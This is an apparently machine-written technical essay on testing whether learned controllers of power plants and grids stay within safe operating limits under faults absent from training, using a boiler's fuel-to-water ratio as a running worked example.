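# Testing whether learned controllers of physical systems keep within safe limits under faults they were not trained on

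## Learned controllers, operating boundaries and anomalies

A controller is a device or program that turns measurements and a goal into commands for the pumps, valves and motors of a physical system. Electronic controllers now run power stations, chemical works and most factory machinery. For most of the history of controllers, engineers worked out the control rule themselves. A learned controller gets its rule from data. A training program fits a model to a simulator, or to years of sensor records, until the model's commands produce the results its designers want. Those data contain few breakdowns, so good results in normal operation are weak evidence about what the controller will do when a pump wears out or a sensor drifts. Engineers need to test separately whether it keeps the plant within safe limits under such faults.

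### One turn around the loop

In a power plant where a natural gas boiler makes steam for a turbine, the operator might ask for 150 megawatts of electricity. Sensors measure the fuel flow, the flow and temperature of the water entering the boiler (the feedwater), the steam pressure and the electrical output. The controller uses these readings and the target to compute two commands, a fuel flow and a feedwater flow. Actuators, here a fuel valve and a feedwater pump, carry them out. The steam temperature and electrical output change, and a moment later the controller uses new sensor readings to compute its next commands. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller's commands affect the measurements it receives next.

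### How engineers make a controller

The commonest controller in industry is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). It works from a single number, the error e, which is the target value minus the measured one, and computes the command u as

u(t) = K × [ e(t) + (1/Tᵢ) ∫ e dt + T_d × de/dt ]

The first term responds to the present error, the integral to the accumulated error, and the derivative to how the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants K, Tᵢ and T_d. While any steady error remains, the integral keeps growing and the command keeps changing, so the loop can settle only at zero error. Each loop handles only one measurement and one command, so separate PID loops on the fuel valve and the feedwater pump do not coordinate the two flows unless an engineer adds a link between them.

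Model-predictive control handles several variables at once. The controller contains a mathematical model of the plant and a written list of limits. At each step it searches for the sequence of future commands that has the best predicted result without breaking any limit, applies only the first command, and repeats the search with fresh measurements. Often it only chooses targets, and PID loops beneath it move the valves. A real advantage is that an inspector can read the limits. The difficulty is that somebody has to build the model and a computer has to solve it in time. A coal-fired generating unit has 70 to 100 major control variables. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that most attempts to optimise such a unit split it into small subsystems and treat each one separately.

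In reinforcement learning, a program issues commands, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its policy (the mapping from states to commands) to raise the total reward over time. Operators don't allow this kind of trial and error on a working boiler, so training happens in a simulator or "offline" on stored records. Zhan and colleagues fitted a neural-network simulator to a plant's operating history, then trained a policy on both real and simulated records, with a reward that weighted combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower nitrogen-oxide emissions at 0.2. Four large Chinese power plants put the system into service. A more cautious design has a conventional controller issue the final commands. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026) used reinforcement learning to find good parameters on a simulated industrial benchmark and fed them to a simple,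 tuned PID controller.

A model can also learn from operating records by reproducing the command that went with a given state and result. In *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in this way to answer a written request for power with a numerical command and an explanation.

Some learned models influence what happens to a plant without issuing commands. The wider term "decision model" includes them, because it covers any learned model whose output sets, recommends or approves an action on a physical system. Alarm detectors are one example. Michau and Fink (2019), in *Unsupervised Fault Detection in Varying Operating Conditions*, trained networks only on healthy gas-turbine data, so that the output measures how far a new reading lies from the healthy ones, and an alarm goes off above a threshold. Classifiers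 that declare a power grid secure or insecure are another example, because an operator who reads "secure" decides to take no action. Arowolo, Yang and Cremer (2026), in *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model*, studied such classifiers on a simulated 68-node network. The classifier receives the grid's voltages and power flows from before any fault and predicts whether the grid would stay stable if a particular fault struck.

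### The operating boundary

Write x for the state of the plant and u for the commands. The plant is safe while every inequality on a list holds:

g₁(x, u) ≤ 0, g₂(x, u) ≤ 0, …, gₘ(x, u) ≤ 0

The operating boundary separates the states and commands that satisfy every item on the list from those that don't. Items that involve a single quantity, such as a maximum pressure, are easier to learn and monitor than items that relate several quantities.

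The boiler has one of the second sort. Its steam must not carry too much heat per kilogram, a quantity called enthalpy. In the simulator that Lee and colleagues used, the enthalpy of the steam leaving the boiler, in kilojoules per kilogram, is

h_out = h_in + 0.9 × 50,000 × (fuel flow / water flow)

Here 50,000 is the heat from burning a kilogram of methane, 0.9 is the share of that heat that reaches the water, and h_in is the enthalpy of the feedwater, which enters at 250 °C. At that temperature and 130 bar, h_in is 1,086, according to the steam tables of the US standards institute NIST. The simulator accepts values of h_out up to 3,900, so the fuel can add at most 2,814. This means 45,000 × (fuel flow / water flow) ≤ 2,814, so the water flow must be at least about 16 times the fuel flow (15.99).

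With 8 kg/s of fuel and 140 kg/s of water, h_out is 3,657, which is within the limit of 3,900. Cutting the water to 120 kg/s raises h_out to 4,086, past the limit. Both flows are still within the simulator's ranges, 2.7 to 10 kg/s for fuel and 42 to 155 kg/s for water, so neither flow meter alone shows that the limit has been passed. A thermometer in the steam pipe comes closest, because an enthalpy of 3,900 corresponds to about 720 °C at 130 bar. But that temperature varies with pressure, from about 712 °C at 100 bar to 724 °C at 150 bar, and the thermometer registers the heat only once the steam is already hot.

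The water flow also has an upper limit, because the simulator requires steam to be at most 5 per cent liquid by mass. At 130 bar, this means the water flow can be at most about 30 times the fuel flow. A controller that keeps adding water to avoid overheating will eventually exceed this limit. Only about 36 per cent of the flow pairs within the two separate ranges satisfy both the overheating and moisture limits, so an alarm on each flow meter would miss many bad combinations. The range of permitted water flows also narrows as demand grows, from 51.5 kg/s at 150 megawatts to 3.6 kg/s at 219.5 megawatts and 0.2 kg/s at 224.5 megawatts.

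The figure of 3,900 is illustrative. Lee and colleagues describe it as the edge of the simulator's range of steam properties, and it is not the point at which a real plant would shut down automatically. Steam at 540 °C, a more usual temperature for a power station, has an enthalpy of only 3,445 at this pressure. The formula also describes steady operation, whereas the metal and water in a real boiler store heat and respond with a delay. The form of the limit, a ratio between two flows, does apply to real equipment.

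A learned controller may have been trained on a weaker form of its limits than these inequalities. Zhan and colleagues turned the requirements on load, internal pressure and temperature into cost functions, added them up with weights chosen by experts, and trained the policy to keep the expected total below a threshold. A policy can meet that condition and still occasionally break an individual limit. A test of such a controller therefore has to check each inequality separately at every moment of the run.

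### Faults, anomalies and the edge of the data

An anomaly is any departure from normal operation. It may come from a disturbance, which is an outside influence that nobody controls, such as a sudden drop in demand; from an unusual condition, such as an exceptionally cold week; or from a fault. The International Federation of Automatic Control's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its acceptable or usual condition, such as wear in a pump. If the pump stops for good, that is a failure, the permanent loss of a required function. Conventional controllers are designed to counter disturbances, but engineers have to design specially for faults.

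The effect of an anomaly on a learned controller depends on where it takes the plant relative to the training data. The training support is the region of states, commands and conditions that those data cover. The model interpolates between examples inside this region and extrapolates outside it. The support can have gaps. For example, if the records contain many hours at 8 kg/s of fuel and many at 120 kg/s of water, but none with both together, that combination lies outside the support. In 2019, Michau and Fink wrote that learning methods interpolate well but called robust extrapolation "a largely unsolved problem". Some training methods therefore discourage the controller from leaving the support. Zhan and colleagues, for instance, reduced the reward for simulated steps that fell where real records were sparse. Such methods restrain only the controller's own choices, so a broken pump can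 still push the plant outside the support.

Data are out-of-distribution when they come from conditions that differ from those that produced the training data. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that the field has no agreed precise definition of the term and that usage varies between problems. They also note that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when the conditions have not changed, because it had too few examples of them.

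This name covers two different changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to the right answer stays the same. For example, if an operator demands more power than the boiler has ever delivered, the flows reach new values, but the water flow must still be 16 times the fuel flow. In a concept shift, the rule itself changes. If the feedwater meter starts to read 10 per cent high, a displayed ratio of 16 now means a true ratio of about 14.5 and steam at roughly 4,180 kJ/kg, and the displayed ratio must be at least 17.6 to stay safe. Because the readings still look ordinary, a monitor that only checks for unfamiliar readings can miss this fault completely.

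Whether a fault gives a model a new input under the old rule or changes the rule can depend on what the engineers chose to measure. If a feedwater heater breaks and the water arrives at 200 °C instead of 250 °C, the minimum ratio drops to 14.8. This is a new input under the old rule if the model receives the feedwater temperature, but otherwise the rule has changed.

Arowolo and colleagues make the same point about power grids. Whether a grid survives a fault depends on the grid's state beforehand and on the fault's location, its duration and which line is lost. A classifier trained for one fault is specific to that fault, and its error on a different one has no upper bound. They therefore added the fault's location to the model's inputs, so that a new fault becomes another point among the known ones in the input space. This worked well when the training data included another fault at the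 same location. At locations absent from the training data, it was only slightly more accurate than the cruder methods.

### Why plant records hold so few faults

Michau and Fink had about a year of data from 112 gas turbines. Twelve suffered the failure under study, a broken stator vane in the compressor, and the rest had no identifiable fault. Even for the healthy machines, one year did not cover every relevant operating condition. Examples of faults are normally scarce, mostly because designs are robust and maintenance crews replace parts before they break. Because many kinds of fault are possible, the few that occur leave most kinds without an example. The records also contain hardly any commands that a sensible operator would not give.

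A simulator can produce faults on demand, but it may not produce enough dangerous cases to be useful. The boiler simulator returns no output above 3,900, so a training set drawn from it has no examples above that value. On the grid, simple random sampling rarely finds insecure states. For one fault in the study by Arowolo and colleagues, only 1 per cent of the sampled states were insecure. An older method, which weights every error equally, recognised 3.1 per cent of those insecure states, and the new model recognised 58.9 per cent. A classifier that answered "secure" every time would have been 99 per cent accurate on that fault, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when dangerous cases are rare.

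Training a detector only on healthy data, as was done for the turbines, avoids the shortage of fault data. But the detector then cannot easily distinguish a fault from a normal condition missing from its training data, so an expert has to check each alarm by hand.

### Why a wrong command costs more than a wrong prediction

If a model forecasts tomorrow's steam temperature badly, an engineer can compare the forecast with the reading and throw it away without any harm to the boiler. But a wrong command changes the boiler itself, and Lee and colleagues observe that its effects "cannot simply be discarded".

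Feedback can make a controller's mistake worse. If the controller wrongly cuts the water from 140 to 120 kg/s, the next readings come from overheated steam, a state that may not appear in the training data. The next command is then an extrapolation and probably a worse one. Feedback can also help the controller correct a small mistake, because each command is followed by a new measurement. It is hard to tell which effect will be stronger from the model's average error on stored records, because those records show how the plant responded to commands the model did not issue. For that reason, Sinha and colleagues want engineers to judge the competence of the whole system as it runs in its feedback loop, rather than the accuracy of the learned part on separate samples.

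When a decision model only advises, the harm from a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. If a classifier labels a secure grid insecure, the operator may run the grid more cautiously than necessary, which costs some money. If it labels an insecure grid secure, nobody takes precautions and the grid remains exposed to a fault.

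## Stating the claim: what structural extrapolation means and when it is possible

A claim that a learned controller will keep a plant safe under unfamiliar faults is a claim about its behaviour outside the training support. The strongest form of that claim is structural extrapolation, which means that the model behaves correctly outside the support because it has captured a relation that governs the system both inside and outside it. The Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow are such a relation, since they describe both smooth and turbulent flow. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) point out in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that a neural network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulent flow very badly.

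The word "because" matters, since a model can be right outside its data by luck. Suppose the boiler's records cover fuel flows from 4 to 8 kg/s, and the old controller always supplied 17 times as much water as fuel, so the water flow ran from 68 to 136 kg/s. A learned controller might copy that ratio. If demand then takes the fuel to 9 kg/s, it commands 153 kg/s of water and the steam stays at 3,733 kJ/kg, under the limit of 3,900. But if the feedwater arrived hotter, at 1,300 kJ/kg instead of 1,086, the same ratio would give steam at 3,947. Staying within the limit would then take 17.3 times as much water as fuel, but the controller would still supply 17 times as much.

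A testable claim must specify the limit, the conditions and the size of the departure. For the boiler, it might read: "With feedwater at 250 °C and fuel between 4 and 8 kg/s, the controller keeps the steam below 3,900 kJ/kg when the pump loses up to 30 per cent of its flow." The claim must also specify which of four grades of novelty it covers.

### Four grades of novelty

**A known quantity can go beyond its trained range**, as when the fuel flow reaches 9 kg/s but the records stop at 8. Neural networks typically fail here by levelling off. Dakhmouche and Gorji proved that the output of a network with one input and tanh or sigmoid units (smooth functions that flatten out at both ends) approaches a constant as the input moves away from the training interval. If the water command levelled off at 136 kg/s, the top of the recorded range, the steam at 9 kg/s of fuel would reach 4,064. The theorem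 concerns the limit far from the data. How soon the flattening starts depends on the fitted weights, so a small step outside the range may do no harm.

An input can also combine in-range values in a new way. Suppose an operator runs 6 kg/s of fuel with 120 kg/s of water. Both flows are common in the records, but a water-to-fuel ratio of 20 never occurs. This combination happens to be safe, with steam at 3,336. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) calls such cases "out-of-combination". They are probably normal in a plant with many sensors. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) cites work arguing that, with many inputs, most test points lie outside the convex hull of the training data (the smallest region without dents that contains all of it).

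A new fault can leave the form of the plant's equations unchanged. For example, if the feedwater pump weakens and can deliver only 80 kg/s, the equations keep the same terms and only one number in them, the pump's capacity, changes. This is harder than a new combination because the controller's commands stop having their usual effect. A controller that commands more water when the steam is too hot still gets no more than 80 kg/s.

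**A fault can change the system's equations or layout.** Suppose a pipe splits between the water meter and the boiler. The meter still reads 102 kg/s, but 22 kg/s leaks out and only 80 kg/s reaches the boiler. At 6 kg/s of fuel, the displayed ratio is an ideal 17 while the steam is at about 4,460. Even a model that has learned the exact minimum ratio will classify this as safe, because its formula has no term for lost water.

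The grade depends on the model's inputs, as it did with the broken feedwater heater, so whoever states the claim has to list those inputs first. For example, with a second meter at the boiler inlet, the old formula would apply to the split pipe again.

### Two rules that fit the same records

In the pump fault, the boiler is burning 6 kg/s of fuel with 102 kg/s of water when the pump weakens and the water flow falls to 80 kg/s. Two simple rules for judging whether the boiler is safe are "the fuel flow is in its usual range" and "the water flow is at least 16 times the fuel flow". Every hour in the records satisfies both rules, so a training program that scores rules by their fit rates them equally.

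After the fault, the fuel flow of 6 kg/s is still in its usual range. So is the water flow, since the old controller supplied 80 kg/s whenever the fuel was at 4.7. The first rule therefore gives no warning. But the ratio is now 13.3, and the steam settles at

1,086 + 45,000 × (6 / 80) = 4,461 kJ/kg

which is far over the limit. Only the second rule detects this. It also contains the remedy, because a controller that applies it would cut the fuel to 5 kg/s, at which the steam is back at 3,899, just within the limit.

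The records contain two ratios. People chose the limit of 3,900, but the energy balance turns that limit into a minimum ratio of 16. The energy balance holds under any fault, so this minimum is a physical constraint. The ratio of 17 is a surface correlation that appears only because the old controller kept setting it, and it lasts only as long as the pump can deliver what the controller commands.

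An alarm that went off whenever the ratio differed from 17 would also catch the pump fault. But it would go off at 6 kg/s of fuel and 120 kg/s of water too, which is safe. A model that has learned the controller's ratio instead of the physical one can therefore do well on a test that contains only dangerous faults. The test also needs unfamiliar but harmless cases.

### Relations that the old controller put into the data

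In the boiler, the old controller's ratio at least pointed in the right direction, but a relationship found in plant records can also point in the wrong one. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) retells an example from a distillation column, a tower that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Operators return some of the condensed product to the top of the column, a flow called reflux, and more reflux makes the product purer. In the plant's records, however, purity and reflux were negatively correlated, because the controller and the operators raised the reflux whenever purity dropped. A model that treated this correlation as cause and effect would cut the reflux to improve purity, and the product would get worse.

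This is a general hazard of closed-loop data, and collecting more data doesn't help. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a small example of a plant with two unknown parameters and a controller with a gain K. An engineer can work out both parameters from data collected with the controller disconnected, but with it connected, can do so only by knowing K and having data in which the target or an outside disturbance varies.

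When a new controller is trained on an old one's records, installing it also ends the regularity, even if nothing breaks. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a sugar mill where changing the controller altered the data so much that earlier records were no longer relevant for modelling.

The usual remedy is to disturb the plant on purpose. In *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026), the command u is the sum of the feedback f and a known injected signal c. The feedback depends on past measurements, so it can be correlated with the noise in them. The injected signal is independent of that noise, so an engineer can use it to separate the plant's response from the controller's. On the boiler, this could mean varying the ratio randomly between 16.5 and 17.5, where the steam never exceeds 3,813. Siang and colleagues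 also advise checking which records came from closed-loop operation. Plant databases normally store whether each loop was in automatic or manual mode.

### Why data from inside the support cannot settle the matter

The ambiguity in the boiler records has an exact form. Define the safety margin as the water flow minus 16 times the fuel flow, so that a negative margin means overheating. In the records, the water flow is always 17 times the fuel flow, so the margin always equals the fuel flow. The following formula therefore fits every record perfectly, whatever number c is:

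margin = (water − 16 × fuel) + c × (water − 17 × fuel)

The true formula has c = 0. With c = −1, the water flow cancels and the formula reduces to "margin = fuel". During the pump fault, the true margin is 80 − 96 = −16 kg/s, but the formula with c = −1 gives +6 kg/s, wrongly indicating that the system is safe. Both formulas would fit ten more years of records at the same ratio equally well, as they would any test set drawn from those records.

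The same holds for any model and any training support. If we add to the true function a second function that is zero inside the support and arbitrary outside it, the sum fits the data exactly as well as the true function does but can be wrong by any amount outside the support. Choosing between the two requires an assumption or data from outside the support.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, worked out how this argument changes when the two candidates differ slightly inside the support and the measurements are noisy. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the candidates inside the support, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and n the number of independent readings. For any procedure that picks one candidate from the data, there is a candidate that it identifies correctly with probability at most

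Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose ε is a hundredth of σ. With 100 readings the bound is 52 per cent, barely better than a coin toss. With 10,000 it is 69 per cent, and with a million it is so close to 100 per cent that it rules nothing out.

So the result matters only when noise hides the difference. Two years of readings taken every minute would number about a million. Although successive readings are far from independent, noise may be a smaller obstacle in a plant than an old controller that makes the candidates coincide. If the ratio is exactly 17 throughout, ε is zero and the bound stays at 50 per cent however long the records run.

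In their experiments, a network trained to reproduce sin(x) for x between −π and π had an error of 0.3 per cent in that interval and 156 per cent between π and 3π. An otherwise identical network that received sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3 per cent in both intervals. Giving the network sin(x) nearly gives it the answer, so this does not provide a method for a plant whose governing relation is unknown. It does show that an engineer cannot tell the two networks apart by their accuracy on familiar data.

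Data from just outside the support can help choose between candidates. Aguilar and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among candidate sets of inputs for the sine problem. Ordinary cross-validation, which holds back random parts of the training data, picked the right set in 81 per cent of 300 trials. Holding back a strip at the edge of the data picked it every time. For the boiler, raising the water to 105 kg/s at 6 kg/s of fuel gives a true margin of 9, while the formula with c = −1 gives 6. If each measurement of the margin has an error of about 3 kg/s, Aguilar and colleagues' formula for this case gives a 98 per cent chance of choosing correctly between the two from 16 independent readings. However, a third candidate might also agree with the truth in the strip but depart from it further out.

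### The theorem on unseen regimes

The argument so far concerns a fixed relation between inputs and outputs. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, proved a counterpart for models that learn how a system evolves over time. Many systems can settle into more than one long-run behaviour, depending on where they start. The set of starting states that lead to a given behaviour is its basin of attraction. The practical question is whether a model trained on records from one basin can predict what happens if a disturbance pushes the system into another.

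The theorem shows that training data alone do not ensure accuracy in unseen basins. It assumes that the records have no noise and that the model can be of any form with smooth equations of motion. A technical condition excludes systems in which a single trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every state in the unseen region. Even under these favorable assumptions, infinitely many models fit the training basin with zero error but have an error above some fixed amount in the unseen basins.

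Three common types of model, trained on four trajectories from one basin of the Duffing system, a damped oscillator with two resting points, all failed to reproduce the other resting point. More records from the same basin made no difference for the one type tested with different amounts of data. The same architectures learned the whole system when the training data included both basins, so they were capable of representing it. When models that were already correct in both basins were trained further on only one, their error in the other basin rose about twentyfold, while their error in the training basin hardly changed. An engineer who fine-tunes a controller on a plant's recent, uneventful records could do similar damage that the usual accuracy figures would not show.

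Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, got a different result on the same oscillator with a reservoir computer, a fixed random network in which training adjusts only the output weights. After training on ten trajectories from one basin, it located the unseen resting point and correctly predicted which of the two resting points most new starting states would reach. This result is consistent with the theorem, which proves that wrong models exist but not that a particular training method will produce one. Norton and colleagues write that some inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some models over others, is necessary, and they suspect that their fitting method favours simple solutions. The set-ups also differed in that Norton and colleagues gave the network ten observations of each new trajectory before it had to predict, while Göring and colleagues gave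 theirs one.

This success depended on training trajectories that began well away from the resting points. When Norton and colleagues drew the starting states from a square reaching 4 units from the centre instead of 10, the network missed the true resting point at 3.16 and produced a false one near 1.11. A plant that runs steadily for years supplies mostly data from a similarly narrow range. Networks that handled the unseen basin well also still went wrong on starting states farther out than any in training, so success with one grade of novelty is weak evidence of success with another.

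### What has to be true of the fault for extrapolation to work

Because the training data do not determine what happens under new faults, extrapolation succeeds only when a further assumption holds. For a safety claim, it is useful to state each such assumption as a condition on the fault.

#### The fault leaves the relation within a restricted class

If an engineer knows that the safety margin is a weighted sum of the fuel and water flows, the model has only two weights to learn. A single record at a different fuel-to-water ratio determines both. For example, at 6 kg/s of fuel and 108 kg/s of water, the true margin is 12 and the formula above gives 12 + 6c, so c must be zero. The model then predicts the margin correctly under the pump fault, although nothing like that fault is in the data.

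Göring and colleagues proved a general version of this for methods that build equations of motion from a fixed library of terms. If the library contains the right terms, one trajectory from one basin is enough to determine the behaviour in every basin, unless that trajectory satisfies an algebraic equation built from the library's terms. The boiler records satisfy such an equation: water − 17 × fuel = 0.

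They also give a way to check for it, which anyone with the records can run. Multiply every pair of library terms together, add up the products over all the records, and arrange the sums in a matrix. If some combination of terms other than zero gives zero when multiplied by this matrix, the data cannot fix the weights. For two terms, fuel f and water w, that happens when the determinant is zero, and with w = 17f it is:

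Σf² × Σw² − (Σfw)² = (289 − 289) × (Σf²)² = 0

Adding the one record at a ratio of 18 makes the determinant positive. Real readings fluctuate, so it will never be exactly zero. The engineer has to judge whether it is larger than sensor noise alone would make it.

The model class has to be right, though. When Göring and colleagues left the cubic term of the Duffing equation out of the library, the method recovered the motion only locally. Aguilar and colleagues found that both the inputs and the model class have to suit the relation. They fitted the orbital periods of 1,881 planets close to their stars and predicted those of 481 planets farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms, which Kepler's third law relates linearly, was off by 3.8 per cent. A neural network given the same logarithms was off by 61 per cent, and one given the raw quantities was off by 79 per cent. In a simulated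 two-part chemical reaction system, linear regression on the correct product terms had no measurable error outside the training range, while a neural network given the same terms had an error of 17 per cent.

Partly correct knowledge can be worse than none. Aguilar and colleagues tested a model on an artificial problem with four interacting inputs and gave it the right transformation for only some of them. Its error outside the training data was between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 for a model with no transformation. Models with physics built in rely on the same condition, so they could have the same problem.

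Some methods assume less about the formula and more about the noise. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* covers training data in which only one input varies at a time, as when engineers change the fuel while holding the water constant, and then do the reverse. It assumes that random variation enters before the function is applied, as when a valve opens slightly more or less than commanded. Readings at the edge of the data then give some information about the function just beyond it.

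Structural extrapolation requires that the fault change values in the relation but not the relation's form. A weak pump meets this condition, but a split pipe does not unless the library includes a leak term.

#### The fault respects a known symmetry

A symmetry is a change that leaves the answer the same. Netanyahu and colleagues mention image networks that recognise a pattern wherever it appears in the picture, and models of three-dimensional objects that give correct results for orientations absent from training. The boiler has a symmetry of scale. If the fuel and water flows both double, the enthalpy of the steam stays the same, because only their ratio enters the formula. A model that receives the ratio as its input will treat 9 kg/s of fuel with 153 kg/s of water the same as 8 kg/s with 136 kg/s. Using the ratio thus turns new flows into inputs covered by the training data. Sine and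 cosine inputs do the same for a repeating signal.

But the symmetry can't relate a ratio of 17 to one of 13.3, because changing the scale doesn't change the ratio. It therefore covers high demand but not the pump fault. A fault can also break the symmetry. If a split pipe loses a constant 22 kg/s, a metered ratio of 17 means a true ratio of 13.3 at 6 kg/s of fuel and 14.3 at 8 kg/s, so the true ratio now depends on scale.

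#### The fault relates to known cases as they relate to each other

Netanyahu and colleagues proposed a method that requires neither a formula nor a symmetry. They call it transductive, because it makes each prediction by comparing the new case with a particular training case. It has three steps:

1. In training, the model receives pairs of known cases. From one case (the anchor) and the difference between the two, it learns to predict the answer for the other.
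2. When a new case arrives, the method searches the training data for an anchor whose difference from the new case resembles a difference that occurred in training.
3. The model combines that anchor with that difference.

For example, suppose the model has to find the minimum water flow for 9 kg/s of fuel. The anchor is 8 kg/s, which needs a water flow of 128, and the difference is +1. In training, raising the fuel flow by 1 kg/s, as from 5 to 6 or from 7 to 8, always added 16 to the water flow, so the answer is 144. The anchor and the difference are both familiar, so the model only has to combine them in a new way instead of handling an input outside its training range.

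New combinations of anchor and difference are not automatically easy to predict, so the method also requires the prediction to be a product of two vectors, one computed from the difference and the other from the anchor. The predictions can be arranged in a table with anchors along the top and differences down the side. In the simplest case, where each vector is a single number, three corners of a rectangle in the table determine the fourth. If the three are 2, 6 and 5, with the 2 diagonally opposite the missing corner, the missing value is 6 × 5 / 2 = 15. In general, the training data have to cover three blocks of the table well enough to determine the fourth, and the vectors must vary enough for the calculation to work.

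Under these conditions, and if the training error is small enough to begin with, Netanyahu and colleagues proved that

test risk ≤ training risk × κ² × (1 + 64 M⁴/σ⁴)

Here risk means mean squared error, κ measures how unevenly the data cover the table, M bounds the size of the true answers, and σ (no longer the noise) measures how much the vectors vary. Because the training data must cover three whole blocks, κ is at least 3. With κ = 3 and M = σ = 1, the multiplier is 585, so a typical error could grow 24-fold without violating the guarantee. The theorem shows that this kind of extrapolation is possible in principle, but it provides only a very loose safety margin.

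The boiler also shows a limit of the method. If all the records have the same ratio of water to fuel, 17:1, the difference between any two of them has that ratio too. Adding such a difference to any anchor gives another point at 17:1, so the method cannot reach the pump fault, at 6 kg/s of fuel and 80 kg/s of water, from these records. To reach it, the method needs a record of a similar event elsewhere, such as a loss of 22 kg/s of water at 8 kg/s of fuel. The model could then apply that loss to the anchor at 6 kg/s of fuel and 102 kg/s of water, and the predicted margin would fall from 6 to the correct −16.

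In *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) extended the idea from single cases to whole tasks. In their illustration, a cannon's test shots cover launch speeds from 30 to 60, and the target needs 65. A conventional network falls short. Theirs has learned how 5 extra units of speed change a trajectory, and it applies that change to the trajectory at 60. The method also covers tasks that combine known parts in new ways. On artificial functions made of a sine wave plus a trend, it reduced the mean squared error outside the training range from 0.28 to 0.051. On exponential functions the improvement was smaller, from 1.25 to 0.80. They tested the method on mathematical functions and language-model tasks, but not on physical plants.

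If each fault counts as a task, the method suits a pump somewhat more worn than any in the records, or a worn pump together with a drifting meter when each has occurred separately. The model needs a few readings from the new fault before it can choose an anchor, and the steam may already be overheating by then. For combined faults, it also needs training records labelled with how the faults relate to one another. The main assumption is what Ousherovitch and Wang call reachability, meaning that the anchor and the change that leads from it to the new task must both occur somewhere in training. The method can't handle a task that involves a "completely alien mechanism", such as the split pipe in a boiler whose records contain no leaks.

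## Choosing which faults, conditions and plants to withhold from training

A fault is new to a model only if the training data contain nothing like it. Engineers choose those data, so they can create a new fault for a test by keeping every example of a known type of anomaly out of training and using those examples only to test the finished model. The withheld anomaly stands in for faults that nobody has met yet. It is a poor stand-in if a very similar anomaly stays in the training data, so most of the work is deciding which anomalies count as too similar.

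### Drawing up the split

Choosing which faults to withhold starts with a list of fault mechanisms, or physical causes. Alarm codes are a bad substitute because a single cause can set off several alarms, and different causes can set off the same one. For the boiler's water supply, the list might contain a worn pump, a blocked strainer upstream of the pump, a flow meter that reads high, a split pipe downstream of the meter and a broken feedwater heater.

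The engineers then sort the list into groups, putting faults together if they share a cause or look the same in the readings. For example, a worn pump and a blocked strainer both cut the water flow while every meter stays accurate, so a controller trained on blocked strainers has in effect trained on worn pumps too.

The faulty meter and the split pipe are a less obvious pair. Suppose the boiler burns 6 kg/s of fuel and the meter shows 102 kg/s of water. If the meter reads 10 per cent high, only 92.7 kg/s reaches the boiler. The same amount reaches it if the meter is accurate but 9.3 kg/s leaks out downstream of the meter. In both cases the meter reads the same and the steam settles at about 3,998 kJ/kg, above the limit of 3,900. The effects of the two faults differ only when the load changes, because the meter's error grows with the flow and a leak of constant size does not.

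Next, the engineers withhold one group, train on the rest, test on the withheld group, and repeat this for each group. They should report every group's score, because an average can hide a group on which the controller always fails. They will probably train the controller they deploy on all the groups, so these scores describe the training method more than that particular controller.

Fault severity needs its own split between training and test data. With 17 times as much water as fuel, the boiler can lose about 6 per cent of its water before the steam passes the limit. The controller can ignore smaller losses but has to cut the fuel for larger ones. If the training data stop at a 5 per cent loss, they contain no pump fault that requires action, so a test at 20 per cent requires a new response. If the training data run to 15 per cent, the same test requires only a larger fuel cut. Both designs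 withhold "severe faults", so a test report has to state the severity at which the training data stop and the severity at which the right response changes.

Operating modes matter for a similar reason. The boiler's range of permitted water flows narrows as demand grows, so a controller has more room for error when handling a pump fault at low load than at high load. The engineers should also train on a fault at low load and test on the same fault at high load, and do the same for start-up and shutdown. Testing on a plant withheld from training then shows whether the model has learned about boilers in general or only about one boiler, with its drifting meters and its operators' habits.

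If a controller fails when tested on a new fault, at high load, in a new plant, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Withholding faults, conditions and plants one at a time takes longer but avoids this problem. A combined test is still worth running at the end, since a real emergency may well involve several changes together.

The number of independent events limits what any of these tests can show. The gas-turbine records that Michau and Fink used contain twelve failures. If a detector caught all twelve, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, because a detector with that miss rate has a 5 per cent chance of catching twelve in a row. To show at the same 95 per cent confidence level that its miss rate is below 5 per cent, a detector would have to catch 59 failures without a miss. Splitting the records into thousands of short segments does not help, because segments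 from the same failure are not independent.

### How a withheld fault gets back into training

The most common error is to split overlapping windows from the same recording between the training and test sets. Suppose a pump fault lasts an hour, the sensors record once a minute, and the training program uses every ten-minute window. The hour yields 51 windows, and each shares nine of its ten readings with the next. If the program randomly assigns 80 per cent of the windows to training, a typical test window has a 96 per cent chance of having at least one adjacent window in the training set. The model can then score well by recognising the event without having learned anything about pump faults.

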